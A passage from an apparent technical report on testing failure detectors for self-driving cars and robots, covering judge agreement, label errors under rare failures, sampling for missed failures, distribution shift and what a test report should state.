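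Each judge leaves 99 percent of clips unmarked, so chance alone would produce 98.02 percent agreement. The judges actually agree on 98 percent, which gives a kappa of about −0.01, slightly worse than chance. If both had marked five of the same clips as failures, they would agree on 99 percent of clips and kappa would be about 0.5.

Low agreement may mean that the cases are ambiguous or that the judges are careless. Carelessness caused some of the disagreement in a study by Chong and colleagues, who found that some online workers spent unreasonably little time on the reviews. After the researchers added safeguards, kappa rose from 0.131 to 0.464, and the number of reviews without a majority fell from 552 to 358 out of 1,310.

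Cases that remain disputed should stay in the test as a separate group. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their recordings and replaced any with a wrong or ambiguous label. That gives cleaner labels but probably makes the test easier. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 clear failures and 16 of 40 disputed ones. Its recall is 90 percent without the disputed cases and 76 percent if they all count as failures. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the disputed cases change the result.

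When true failures are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort a detector's measured performance. Suppose a detector monitors a million windows, 10 of which are failures, and it catches 8 of them and raises 8 false alarms. Its precision is 50 percent. If the judges overlook 4 of the failures it caught, its measured precision falls to 25 percent, even though only 4 labels in a million are wrong. Labeling ordinary windows as failures mostly affects recall. If the judges do this to 1 ordinary window in 10,000, about 100 false failures join the 10 real ones, and measured recall could fall from 80 percent to about 7 percent.

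Alarms are few, so evaluators can have extra judges review every one. The judges shouldn't know which clips set off the detector, or they may be too ready to count its alarms as correct. Checking the silent windows is harder. If a random sample of 3,000 contains no failures, the rule of three still puts the 95% upper bound at about 1,000 missed failures in the full million. It is more efficient to sample heavily from windows that scored just below the threshold or set off a different detector, and then weight the results as in importance sampling.

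### What a test report should state

A detector that does well in one setting can do much worse in another. Gupta and colleagues tested a leading classifier from a public contest for predicting collisions from dashcam videos. Its recall fell from 52 percent on videos from the contest's collection to 18 percent on a different collection. In a separate experiment, a collision monitor for an indoor robot had no false alarms in the building it was trained for, but raised them in 93.7 percent of safe runs in another building.

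For readers to judge whether a detector's figures apply to their own fleet or city, a test report should state:

- how the evaluators defined a failure, and whether they counted windows, runs or events
- how many independent failures of each type the test contained, with recall and confidence limits for each
- whether those failures occurred naturally or came from inserted errors, generated scenes, a search or near misses, and what weights the evaluators used
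- how often failures occurred in ordinary operation, and how the evaluators found the ones that set off no alarm
- the places, weather, sensors and software versions, and whether any also appeared in the training data
- the alarm threshold, and whether the evaluators fixed it before the test
- how many people judged each case, what they saw, how well they agreed and what happened to disputed cases
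- how much lead time the alarms gave, and for which fallback

Measuring recall separately for each failure type is useful because the mix of failures varies by place. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of school bus failures and 50 percent of flood failures. In a dry city where 90 percent of failures involve school buses and the rest involve floods, its overall recall is 90.5 percent. In a wet city where 80 percent involve floods and the rest involve school buses, it is 59 percent. An engineer in the wet city can calculate the 59 percent from the recall for each type, but not from the dry city's overall recall.

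The false alarm rate is much easier to measure again, because ordinary driving is plentiful. At a rate of 1 percent, 28 hours of driving in the new city would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent if the alarms are independent. A test set also needs to be replaced regularly. Rahmani and colleagues quote the argument that a rare situation stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and designed for it. A detector may catch every flood in an old test set because its makers have spent years studying those floods.
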